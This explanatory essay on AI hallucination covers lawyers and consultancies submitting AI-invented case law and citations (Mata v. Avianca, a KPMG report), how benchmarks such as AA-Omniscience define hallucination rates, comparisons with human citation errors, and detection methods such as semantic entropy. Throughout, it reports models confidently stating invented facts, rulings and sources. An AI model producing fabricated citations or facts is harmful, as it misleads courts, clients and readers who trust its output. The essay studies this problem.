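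In court, the person who signs a document is responsible for its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose a motion, and their submission cited at least six rulings that didn't exist. When the court asked about the rulings, they supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, as much for continuing to defend the rulings as for citing them.

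That case is one of the earliest in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. He lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by an AI system, plus a few where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives two of the earlier case totals. The latest total comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that copied it from Charlotin's page.

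| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total is still rising quickly, but the pace has been steady since December 2025. That could mean lawyers have become more careful while using AI more, or that Charlotin and his helpers can process only a limited number of cases a day. Nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed, so the database can't show whether sanctions deter anyone.

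Of the 1,492 American cases, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases record a professional sanction, and among the 158 that record a payment, the median was $3,000. The largest payment, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was over $110,000. The court found that deleting the invented cases while leaving the legal claims they supported was a cover-up rather than a correction.

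Lawyers often receive lighter penalties if they are honest after making a false statement. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern for his invented cases was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Penalties like these give lawyers a reason to correct the record, so they work partly as a check on further false statements.

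Courts may mainly be catching the crudest errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were false descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. In HalluHard, models that could search misreported sources much more often than they gave wrong references. The difference may come from older tools or from users who didn't search. But invented cases are also easier to catch, because an opposing lawyer can find one with a single lookup but needs an afternoon of reading to find a false description of a real case.

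The people meant to catch such errors can make them too. A post by guestposter, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case, which apparently came from an AI answer to a web search. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order contained an invented ruling, invented passages of legislation and statements from people who didn't exist. The judge called the errors clerical. A clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026 an appeal court removed the judge from the case.

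### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June 2026 GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, announced that much of the report was false. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* lists false claims about how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI. All four disputed what KPMG had written about them. GPTZero gains business from such discoveries, but the *Financial Times* verified the errors independently.

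According to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, GPTZero found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources and that the other 40 had fake titles. Enterprise DNA, a training company, says that 28 of those 40 were altered versions of real sources, with reworded titles and made-up details, which leaves 12 that were worse.

Careless use of AI search may have caused the errors, as The Decoder suggests, but KPMG hasn't explained them. If The Decoder is right, the author had access to sources and still got most of the citations wrong, and several later checks must also have failed. Even someone with no expertise in AI could have found that most of the titles were wrong by searching for them, and could have exposed the false case studies with one email to each organisation.

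Other large firms besides KPMG have published such reports. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, describes in its magazine how Deloitte had to amend two reports and how EY Canada recalled one in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. These firms audit other companies' accounts, so they must know how to check a figure against a document. They may not have taken the same care with marketing material, where no court or regulator demands it and mistakes seldom have consequences.

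KPMG withdrew the report after the errors became public, about eight months after publishing it.

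## How often people and models err, and how far the errors spread

GPTZero faulted 40 of the 45 citations in KPMG's report, an error rate of 89%. That rate doesn't measure what share of the report's statements were false, because most sentences in a report have no citation. Error rates for people and models differ in what they count and what they divide by, so two equally reliable speakers can have very different rates.

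### One set of answers, four rates

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 80 wrong, and declines the other 320. Model B gets 850 right and 100 wrong, and declines 50.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right ÷ all questions | 60% | 85% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | Wrong ÷ all questions | 8% | 10% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | Wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 11.8% | 10.5% |
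| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | Wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 20% | 66.7% |

Model B's maker and a competitor could both truthfully report its error rate, one as about 10% and the other as 67%. The third row matters most to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received. The fourth measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, and it can give odd results. A model that got 999 questions right and one wrong would score 100%, the worst possible rate, while a model that declined every question would score 0%, the best.

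### The latest figures for models

The company Artificial Analysis uses the fourth measure and calls it the hallucination rate. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), asks for short, exact facts from fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and "25" counts as partly correct. The models have no search tool, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

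The first results, from November 2025, show how much the denominator matters. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. But Haiku declined to answer far more often, and it answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Leaving out partly correct answers, these figures imply that about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, as were about 56% of GPT-5's.

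The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and corrected or replaced others, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a lower net score, 46. The other figures in this table are calculated from those four, again leaving out attempts that were partly correct.

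| Measure | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | about 7% | about 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Fable gets more questions right, but it also guesses much more. Somebody who can check every answer cheaply might still prefer it.

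*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower figure for Carbon than the 11% that Artificial Analysis gives. Artificial Analysis gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, a different Google model, so Voss may have confused the two. Voss also cites an update of 7 November 2026, which could have changed the numbers. The article wrongly treats 4.2% as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates, but the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right.

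Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) makes a related mistake by calling Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because of its net score. Argon has a lower hallucination rate, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

Models have improved a lot on this test in a year. The best net score in Jackson and colleagues' paper was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 the same month, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered about 53% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, so about 41% of its replies were wrong. Carbon's accuracy is only slightly higher, on harder questions, but only about 5% of its replies are wrong. Most of Google's improvement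 therefore came from models declining to answer instead of answering incorrectly.

Companies also publish factuality results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but these can be hard to interpret. Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that hallucinations are down, according to the model's documentation. But he complains that he often couldn't tell what a score meant, and that Google switched which older models it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead. An outside test with a published formula is easier to interpret, though the formula takes some getting used to.

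### Errors in medical papers and newspapers

Some of the best figures on how often careful people misreport their sources come from studies of medical papers. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked up the works these papers cite and checked whether each work supports the statement citing it. The researchers call any statement that cites a source a quotation, even if it doesn't repeat the source's words.

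*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 of these studies and estimated an error rate of 25.4%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated a rate of 16.9%.

The second estimate seems to be lower because errors were counted differently, not because authors became more careful. The first was mostly errors per reference, and the second was errors per quotation. The average paper quotes each reference 1.56 times, so a paper with 50 references has about 78 quotations. If 13 of them are wrong, the error rate is 26% by the first method and 17% by the second. When Baethge and Jergas applied the second method to the 28 older studies, they got 17.0%, and they found no trend in the error rate for quotations published between 1984 and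 2022. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* makes a similar correction, from 24 errors per 100 references to 14.5% of quotations.

About half of the errors are serious. In one of Baethge and Jergas's examples, authors wrote that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome at all. That claim is unsupported unless the authors had other grounds that they didn't cite. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some of the studies also count citing a review instead of the original research as an error, although the statement itself may be sound.

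Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of this kind could plausibly find an error rate between 5% and 46%. They had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the studies. The average error rate in those was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the rest, so the overall average may be too low.

Nearly all these quotations date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the errors are human. In newer papers, it will be harder to tell human errors from AI errors. According to Practical Neurology, an audit in *The Lancet* found that the share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference rose sharply between 2023 and early 2026.

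Newspapers appear to do much worse, but their error rate is again measured differently, as the share of stories with at least one error. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed about 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources for local stories. They found errors in 61% of the stories, including matters of judgment, such as a complaint that the reporter left out something essential. In 2012 Maier, Colin Porlezza and Stephan Russ-Mohl compared factual errors alone, which sources found in 48% of American stories, 52% of Italian ones and 60% of Swiss ones.

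All of these figures count stories with at least one error. If each story made 30 factual claims, and each claim had the same independent chance of being wrong, an error rate of just over 2% per claim would put a mistake in 48% of stories. Some tests of models are similarly strict. In Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, a model gets no credit for a task if its answer contains a single material hallucination.

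### Testing people and models side by side

Researchers have barely begun to compare people and models directly by giving both the same questions under the same rules. In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (2025), Šardi and Repovš of the University of Ljubljana propose a test for both. It builds on the word-list experiments in which people falsely remember that "sleep" was on the list, but it would test long-term knowledge by giving people ambiguous or misleading cues that they have to check against memory. The researchers would record accuracy, reaction times and mental effort, and give models equivalent tasks as prompts.

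Šardi and Repovš expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague, partly because they think models have nothing like the human ability to check a memory. The familiarity signals in Gemma and Claude suggest that this claim about memory is too strong. Šardi and Repovš's paper is a plan with no results yet, so it can't settle the matter.

Another Ljubljana study, *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models* (Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar), reports results for a model but not for people. Three cognitive science students judged 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and found confabulations in 359 (59%). The prompts were meant to produce confabulations, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model confabulates in everyday use. The students didn't always agree. The reliability of one student's judgments was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.82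 when the researchers averaged all three.

*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead applies ideas from the study of patients to a model's errors. It adapts Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to 200 answers from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights. A program sorts the answers using three measurements:

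- how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, as a sign of how confident its delivery was
- how much it elaborated
- how far its stated confidence differed from its accuracy.

Confident, elaborate inventions count as spontaneous and shorter wrong answers as provoked.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3% | 17% |
| Declined | 69% | 0% |
| Confabulated | Not stated | 66% (29% spontaneous, 37% provoked) |

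If a model that used to decline most questions now answers all of them and is usually wrong, the change would look like an improvement if judged by accuracy alone, but a user would also notice the wrong answers to questions it used to decline.

The clinical labels are less convincing than the numbers. All 200 answers were responses to trivia questions, so by Kopelman's definition none was spontaneous. The measurements separate elaborate errors from brief ones, which may be useful, but they don't show that the model has anything in common with a confabulating patient. The program agreed fairly well with the labels people gave to 50 examples, but the study had no human participants whose errors could be compared with the model's.

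Older data on people allow a rough comparison with models. Under Koriat and Goldsmith's moderate incentive, a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, as in Artificial Analysis' net score. Students who produced their own answers got 38.0% of all the questions right, and 76.4% of the answers they gave were right. That gives a hallucination rate of about 19% and a net score of about 26. With the ten-shekel penalty, the hallucination rate fell to about 8%.

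Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% is between the two. But the students answered general-knowledge questions, many of which probably felt familiar, while most people can easily decline a question about coal coke because they know at once that they have no idea. Both groups would have to answer the same questions to show which is better at declining those it can't answer.

### Why most comparisons are unfair

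Most of the available figures make models look worse than a fair comparison would. People writing medical papers could reread their sources, while the models in the Artificial Analysis test had to answer from memory. The writers also chose subjects they knew, but Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on existing models to make sure they were hard enough. And the human figures come from published work, after editors and reviewers had the chance to remove some mistakes, whereas benchmarks grade models' answers without anyone editing them first.

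Other features of the tests favour models. Artificial Analysis tells models that declining is better than being wrong. Few users do this, so models may guess more in ordinary use. A short answer to a single question gives a model only one chance to go wrong, while a journalist has to get dozens of details right. The people who judged Maier's newspaper stories were mostly reading about themselves or their own work, so they could spot mistakes that an ordinary reader, or another language model acting as a judge, would miss.

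HalluHard is most similar to the quotation studies because it checks whether a cited source supports a claim. Among claims that cited a real source, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search misreported the source about 24% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 49%, compared with 17% for the medical authors. The medical authors did better, but the models wrote in minutes about subjects the researchers had picked for their difficulty, and both models date from 2025.

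### How far one error travels

Speakers with the same error rate can spread their errors to very different numbers of people. Even when John Dean told senators his false memory of Nixon rolling back his chair, he was one witness describing one meeting. A popular model answers questions from millions of people on almost any subject.

A language model's errors are harder to anticipate than a person's because it answers questions on so many subjects. A cardiologist seldom has to write about programming, and her colleagues can learn which topics she is reliable on. Jackson and colleagues found that the best models in the six fields they tested came from three companies, so a model that does well in law may not be the best choice for health. Users can't easily tell which model is reliable in a field, because they mostly ask about things they don't know.

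A model can also repeat the same error to everyone who asks. Suppose 10,000 people ask it who founded a small company. If it always gives the same wrong name, asking again or comparing answers with a friend will seem to confirm the name, whereas getting different names would show that something is wrong. Some of these people may publish the name, and a search tool may later return it to a model as evidence.

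A developer can correct a language model's repeated error for every user at once, for instance by updating the model or the documents it searches. Human errors have to be corrected one speaker at a time, and often nobody corrects them. Maier (2007) found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which sources identified factual errors. Medical authors have made quotation errors at about the same rate for four decades.

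Asking a second model helps less if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using data on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when the models came from different companies.

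Suppose two models each get 10% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent and random, both would be wrong on 1% of the questions, and they would agree on the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They would then agree on a wrong answer for 3% of the questions, about nine times as many, and a user who compared their answers would take each agreement as confirmation.

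Open-ended questions can produce shared errors too. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher who isn't widely known, asked 33 models for a biography of himself and counted the mistakes. Thirteen models made no errors, but two from Google and one from Alibaba all dated his doctorate to 2007, a year too early. Models from xAI and OpenAI credited him with a prestigious European research grant he never won.

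One man's biography is a tiny sample, and the longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest, which gave some models many more chances to be wrong. The models may also have made the same errors without a shared source. It is easy to guess a date one year off, and such a grant is a plausible guess for a successful European professor. But a user who compared the models' answers would be misled either way.

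People make correlated errors too, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. But human experts usually have different training and sources, so asking a second expert can bring in new information, whereas asking a second model trained on much the same text may not.

### Estimating the errors nobody catches

Three numbers give a rough estimate of how many errors survive:

uncaught errors = number of claims × error rate × share of errors that readers miss

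The figures in the next table are invented, except the 70%, which is close to the share of planted errors that a single reviewer missed in the *British Medical Journal* study.

| | Claims per day | Error rate | Share missed | Uncaught errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 50 | 4% | 70% | 1.4 |
| One popular chatbot | 1 billion | 1% | 90% | 9 million |

The chatbot is more reliable per claim, with 0.9% of its claims false and uncaught, compared with 2.8% of the analyst's. But it makes a billion claims a day, so it still puts 9 million uncaught errors into circulation daily. Whether this leaves people worse informed depends on what they would have done without the chatbot. If analysts had written the same claims, they would have left 28 million uncaught errors. If nobody would have written them, all 9 million errors are new, but so are the 990 million true claims.

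The error rate and the share of errors that people miss probably affect each other. People tend to stop checking a source that is almost always right. Suppose a developer cuts a model's error rate from 5% to 1%, but its users check less and the share they miss rises from 50% to 90%. Uncaught errors then fall from 2.5% of claims to 0.9%, a drop of 64%, compared with an 80% drop in the error rate.

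Using published figures in this formula also requires knowing whether each rate was measured before or after checking. Baethge and Jergas's 16.9% describes errors that reviewers and editors had missed, so multiplying it by the share that reviewers miss would count the effect of review twice. A model's benchmark score is measured before any user has checked the answers.

### The argument that people do it too

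Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued in interviews and lectures since 2023 that hallucination makes language models more like people, not less. He prefers to call it confabulation and has used John Dean's testimony as an example. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People don't store recordings of events. They rebuild them from what they have learned.
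2. This rebuilding produces wrong details, which people report sincerely and often confidently.
3. A language model doesn't look up stored sentences either. It rebuilds an answer from its weights.
4. A model's invented details are therefore the same kind of error as a person's.
5. So hallucinations don't show that models lack the kind of memory or understanding that people have.

Experiments and Dean's case both strongly support the first two steps. The third is broadly right, although models can reproduce some passages word for word, as people can recite a poem. The fourth is harder to accept, because two systems that both rebuild what they know can still differ in how they check the result. Hinton concedes that chatbots are worse than most people at noticing when they are making something up.

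In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the comparison without naming Hinton. His first premise is that people say false things for many reasons: they lie, misremember, don't think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. This is true, but Hinton's argument depends only on misremembering, which Marcus includes in his list.

Marcus's second premise is that models err through a different process. He says that they don't know truth from falsehood, can't reason reliably and never check their own work. The last claim is too strong. ChatGPT could recognise most of its own snowballed errors afterwards, and models with a search tool can look things up before they answer. Researchers have also found signals inside models that predict wrong answers, but models often answer anyway. His claim about reasoning is better supported, because a model that can reason correctly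 in many cases may still fail in the next one.

His third premise is that a model's true and false statements come from the same process, so even perfect training data would leave some errors. Kalai and colleagues' proof supports this for base models, as long as they don't decline to answer. But the premise doesn't distinguish models from people, because in the word-list experiments the same memory processes presumably produced both the true memories and the false ones.

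Marcus's last premise is that human error doesn't excuse a machine's, because the aim of artificial general intelligence should be to build machines that reason and plan reliably, not to recreate human failings. This is the best part of his argument, and it doesn't depend on how people or models work. Nobody would accept a calculator that got one sum in twenty wrong just because people do too. Hinton could agree with this, since his conclusion is about whether models resemble people, not how reliable they should be.

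Human error rates matter to anyone choosing between a person and a model. Nobody summarises patient notes perfectly, so a hospital needs to know whether the model makes more serious mistakes than the junior doctors who do the work now, and which mistakes the senior doctors would catch. To find out, it would have to give the model and the junior doctors the same notes.

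## Whether a model's errors show in the fluency of its text

A hospital that compares a model with its junior doctors has to check every summary against the patient's notes. It could avoid much of that work if the model's false statements read less smoothly than its true ones, or contained words to which the model gave a low probability. Whether they do depends on how one measures fluency, because different measures can give different results for the same text.

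### Natural, predictable or sure of the answer

Rated naturalness is the most familiar measure. People read a text and judge whether it is grammatical and reads well, without checking its claims.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text and works out what probability it would have given each token after seeing the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

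perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 1/2, and 10 if every token has a probability of 1/10. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model had for each token. The model that scores a text doesn't have to be the one that wrote it.

Researchers who want to know how sure a model was of one fact look only at the probabilities of the tokens that carry the answer, such as a name or a date. These probabilities can be very different in two sentences with nearly the same perplexity.

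Take the sentence "The Eiffel Tower, which stands beside the Seine in Paris, opened to the public in 1889". That is true. If the sentence ends in 1887, the year construction began, it is false. Suppose the sentence has 20 tokens, the year is the last of them, and each of the others has a probability of 0.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Sentence | Probability of the year | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
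| True: "stands", 1889 | 0.6 | 1.98 |
| False: "stands", 1887 | 0.3 | 2.05 |
| True: "looms", 1889 | 0.6 | 2.41 |

The model assigns the right year twice the probability of the wrong one, but this changes the perplexity by less than 4%, because the other 19 tokens are the same. In a paragraph of 200 tokens, the change would be about 0.3%. The third row replaces "stands" with the less expected "looms", which has a probability of 0.01, and this gives the true sentence a higher perplexity than the false one.

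The probability of the year is a much better clue here, but only because the model assigns a higher probability to the right year. If it had learned 1887 from inaccurate guidebooks, the same measure would favour the false sentence.

### Better systems tend to write better and err less

Systems that write smoothly also tend to be accurate. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, held in 2023 and 2024, to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. In 2023, science writers rated the output for fluency and for faithfulness, meaning whether its points matched those of the original abstract. These are the results of the second round of rating, on a scale from 0 to 100.

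| System | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| BoschAI_2 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| PLABA_1 | 98.7 | 96.6 |
| BeeManc_4 | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| PLABA_5 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| PLABA_4 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| MasonNLP_2 | 92.3 | 86.8 |
| Human writers, on average | 97.1 | 96.3 |

Across the six systems, these figures give a correlation of about 0.90 between fluency and faithfulness. Most of that comes from MasonNLP_2, which did worst on both. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.40, and with only five systems left, that could easily be due to chance.

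The first round included some much weaker systems. One of them, PT3M_1, scored 18.2 for fluency and 9.0 for faithfulness, so its poor fluency gave readers clear warning of its errors. But the text from PLABA_3, a baseline the organisers built, read fairly well and mostly failed to convey what the abstracts said, scoring 87.0 for fluency and only 18.8 for faithfulness. PLABA_3 rewrote whole abstracts, and software then matched its sentences to the originals, so bad matching may account for part of the low faithfulness score.

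Ondov and colleagues dropped the fluency rating in 2024, explaining that 98% of the 2023 outputs had been perfectly fluent and that newer models would only improve. The 98% is hard to reconcile with their own results, since it implies an average score of at least 98, and only two of the systems reached that. But they were probably right that fluency would soon stop distinguishing good systems from bad ones. Accuracy still distinguished them in 2024, ranging from 74.4 to 97.7 across the 19 entries.

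The raters also scored how easy each text was for a non-expert to understand, which is another sense of fluency. The most accurate entry, UAmsterdam_2, scored only 48.8 for simplicity, while UM_2 scored above 92 for both simplicity and accuracy. Across all the abstracts, the two scores were not strongly correlated.

### Low perplexity and wrong facts

A user who has already chosen a model needs to know which of its answers to distrust, and she can't learn that from a comparison between systems. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity with accuracy text by text in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Differential privacy is a way of training a model on sensitive records. It limits how much the model can learn from any one record and adds random noise, so that nobody can tell from the model whether a particular record was in the data.

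The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights whose training data ends in 2020. They trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 on science and 124 on AI that were new to it. They did this three times: without a privacy guarantee, with a weaker one, and with a stronger one. Each resulting model then wrote articles from their titles alone. A program split these articles into single claims, and another language model checked each claim against the real article.

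| Training | Supported claims, science | Supported claims, AI |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 56.1% | 37.7% |
| Weaker privacy | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Stronger privacy | 53.5% | 31.6% |

The privately trained models made more errors, but their text often had lower perplexity. Ramesh and colleagues show this topic by topic for the science articles, comparing the model trained with weaker privacy to the one trained without privacy. When they plotted every generated science text, many with low perplexity had poor factual scores, and some with high perplexity had good ones.

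An article about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, may show how this can happen. The model trained without privacy correctly described AlphaEvolve as a model but was wrong about its use. Both private models described a video game. One gave it two types of enemy, and the other invented a developer called Black Hole Interactive. Articles about video games follow a familiar pattern, so once a text begins like one, the next word is easy to predict.

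The evidence has some limits. Ramesh and colleagues present plots but no correlation coefficient, so perplexity could still be weakly related to accuracy. Their automatic checker often disagreed with human annotators about whether an article supported a claim, although both found more unsupported claims from the private model. GPT-J is also an old model that was not trained as an assistant.

The study also tested whether a model makes more errors when its next-token probabilities are more spread out. Private training spread the probability over more tokens, both for the new articles and for articles from GPT-J's original training data, but the private models made more errors only about the new topics. On the old topics, all three versions had about 30% of their claims supported. The difference is probably because the private and non-private models had more likely tokens in common on the old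 topics, since a model can give the right token a lower probability and still rank it first.

### How both findings can be true

Better systems can write more smoothly overall even when each system's smoother answers are no better than its rougher ones. The following invented example divides the texts of each of three systems into a smoother half and a rougher half.

| System | Average fluency | Accuracy of its smoother half | Accuracy of its rougher half |
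|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| Middling | 80 | 70% | 70% |
| Strong | 95 | 90% | 90% |

Keeping only the smoothest of all the texts would select more accurate ones, because most of them would come from the strong system. Sorting the strong system's answers alone in this way would not help, because one in ten would be wrong in both the smoother half and the rougher half.

The real studies also used different measures: human ratings in the competition and perplexity in the privacy study. A more direct test would have people rate each answer from a single model for both fluency and factual accuracy. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, by Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), comes close, using two or three small models for each of nine languages. Annotators wrote 100 questions per language about research papers in language technology and judged over 7,000 answers.

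How fluency and accuracy combined depended on the language:

- In English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Bengali, the main problem was getting the facts right.
- In Gujarati and Telugu, the main problem was fluency.
- In Italian, most answers were both fluent and correct.
- In Malayalam, the answers were spread fairly evenly over all four combinations of fluent or not and correct or not.

With an even spread, readers can learn almost nothing about whether an answer is correct from its fluency. Fluency would therefore have been a poor guide for a Malayalam reader, even though the models often wrote badly in that language. The comparison between languages is rough, because the questions and models differed and a single person judged all the answers in five of the nine languages.

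The type of question was a better clue. Sinha and colleagues label a response a hallucination if it is fluent but false. Among the cases they sorted by question type, 76% of those with questions about a quantity had this label, compared with 35% of those with yes-or-no questions. A guess has a good chance of being right when the answer is yes or no, but hardly ever when it is a number.

They also tried six ready-made hallucination detectors, and none did well. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score around 0.5, the best scored 0.46. Leaving out the badly written answers raised the best score only to 0.53. In both cases the best detector was one that samples several answers and checks whether they agree.

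### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed the best-known method of this kind, semantic entropy, to catch errors that change with the random seed. It works like this:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, for example ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A language model decides this by testing whether each answer implies the other.
3. Estimate the probability of each meaning, either from the token probabilities or by counting the answers in each group.
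4. Calculate the entropy, which is low if one meaning dominates and high if the answers disagree.

If the groups have probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, then

semantic entropy = −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …)

Suppose the question is which river runs through Ely. Seven of the ten answers are the Great Ouse, which is correct, two are the Cam and one is the Nene. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers were the same river and 2.30 if they were ten different rivers.

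Grouping by meaning matters because a model can say the same thing in many ways. "The Great Ouse" and "Ely lies on the River Great Ouse" are different strings of tokens. If all ten answers had different wording, an entropy calculated from the strings would be 2.30 even if every answer named the right river.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had a discrimination score of 0.79 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning. For longer texts such as biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers to those questions agreed with the claim.

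Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. If a model wrongly answers "the Cam" ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model gave the right answer ten times. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that the method catches such systematic errors.

These errors may be common. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many of a model's claims recurred in at least two of the articles it wrote on the same topic. For the model trained without privacy, 20% of the supported claims and 25% of the unsupported claims about AI topics recurred. On science topics, the figures were 24% and 23%. In these articles, a claim the model repeated was no more likely to be true than one it made only once. GPT-J may be unusually prone to this, since it had learned very little about most of the AI topics.

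Published scores for hallucination detectors may also be too high. Many studies decide whether an answer is correct with ROUGE, a measure of how many words it shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can count as a hallucination. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Denis Janiak and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a grading method that agreed better with human judges, and the scores of established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. They also found that measuring the length of an answer could rival some of the more elaborate methods.

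### Wrong, certain, and able to answer correctly

One might expect a model to be certain of a false answer only when it has learned the wrong fact. Adi Simhi of the Technion, an Israeli university, and her colleagues looked for models that were certain of a wrong answer even though they could give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) described their test in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* in February, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended it in *HACK* in October. An error has to pass three checks:

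1. The model can answer the question. It gets it right six times out of six, once when it picks the likeliest token at every step and five times with some randomness.
2. It gives a wrong answer when the same question follows a different introduction.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold, which the researchers set where it best separates right answers from wrong ones.

In the second check, models sometimes made errors even after harmless-looking introductions. Llama 3.1 8B could correctly name the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it said the Arctic fox. Gemma 2 9B changed "pentahedron" to "pentagon" after a similar request.

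The February study used two introductions. In one, a child asked for help with a school project. The other contained deliberate spelling mistakes and described two students who only needed to pass a test. These introductions might have provoked the errors, so the October study measured certainty with 56 ordinary prompts, of a kind that people had rated as neutral. It used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most probable token's, and a version of semantic entropy.

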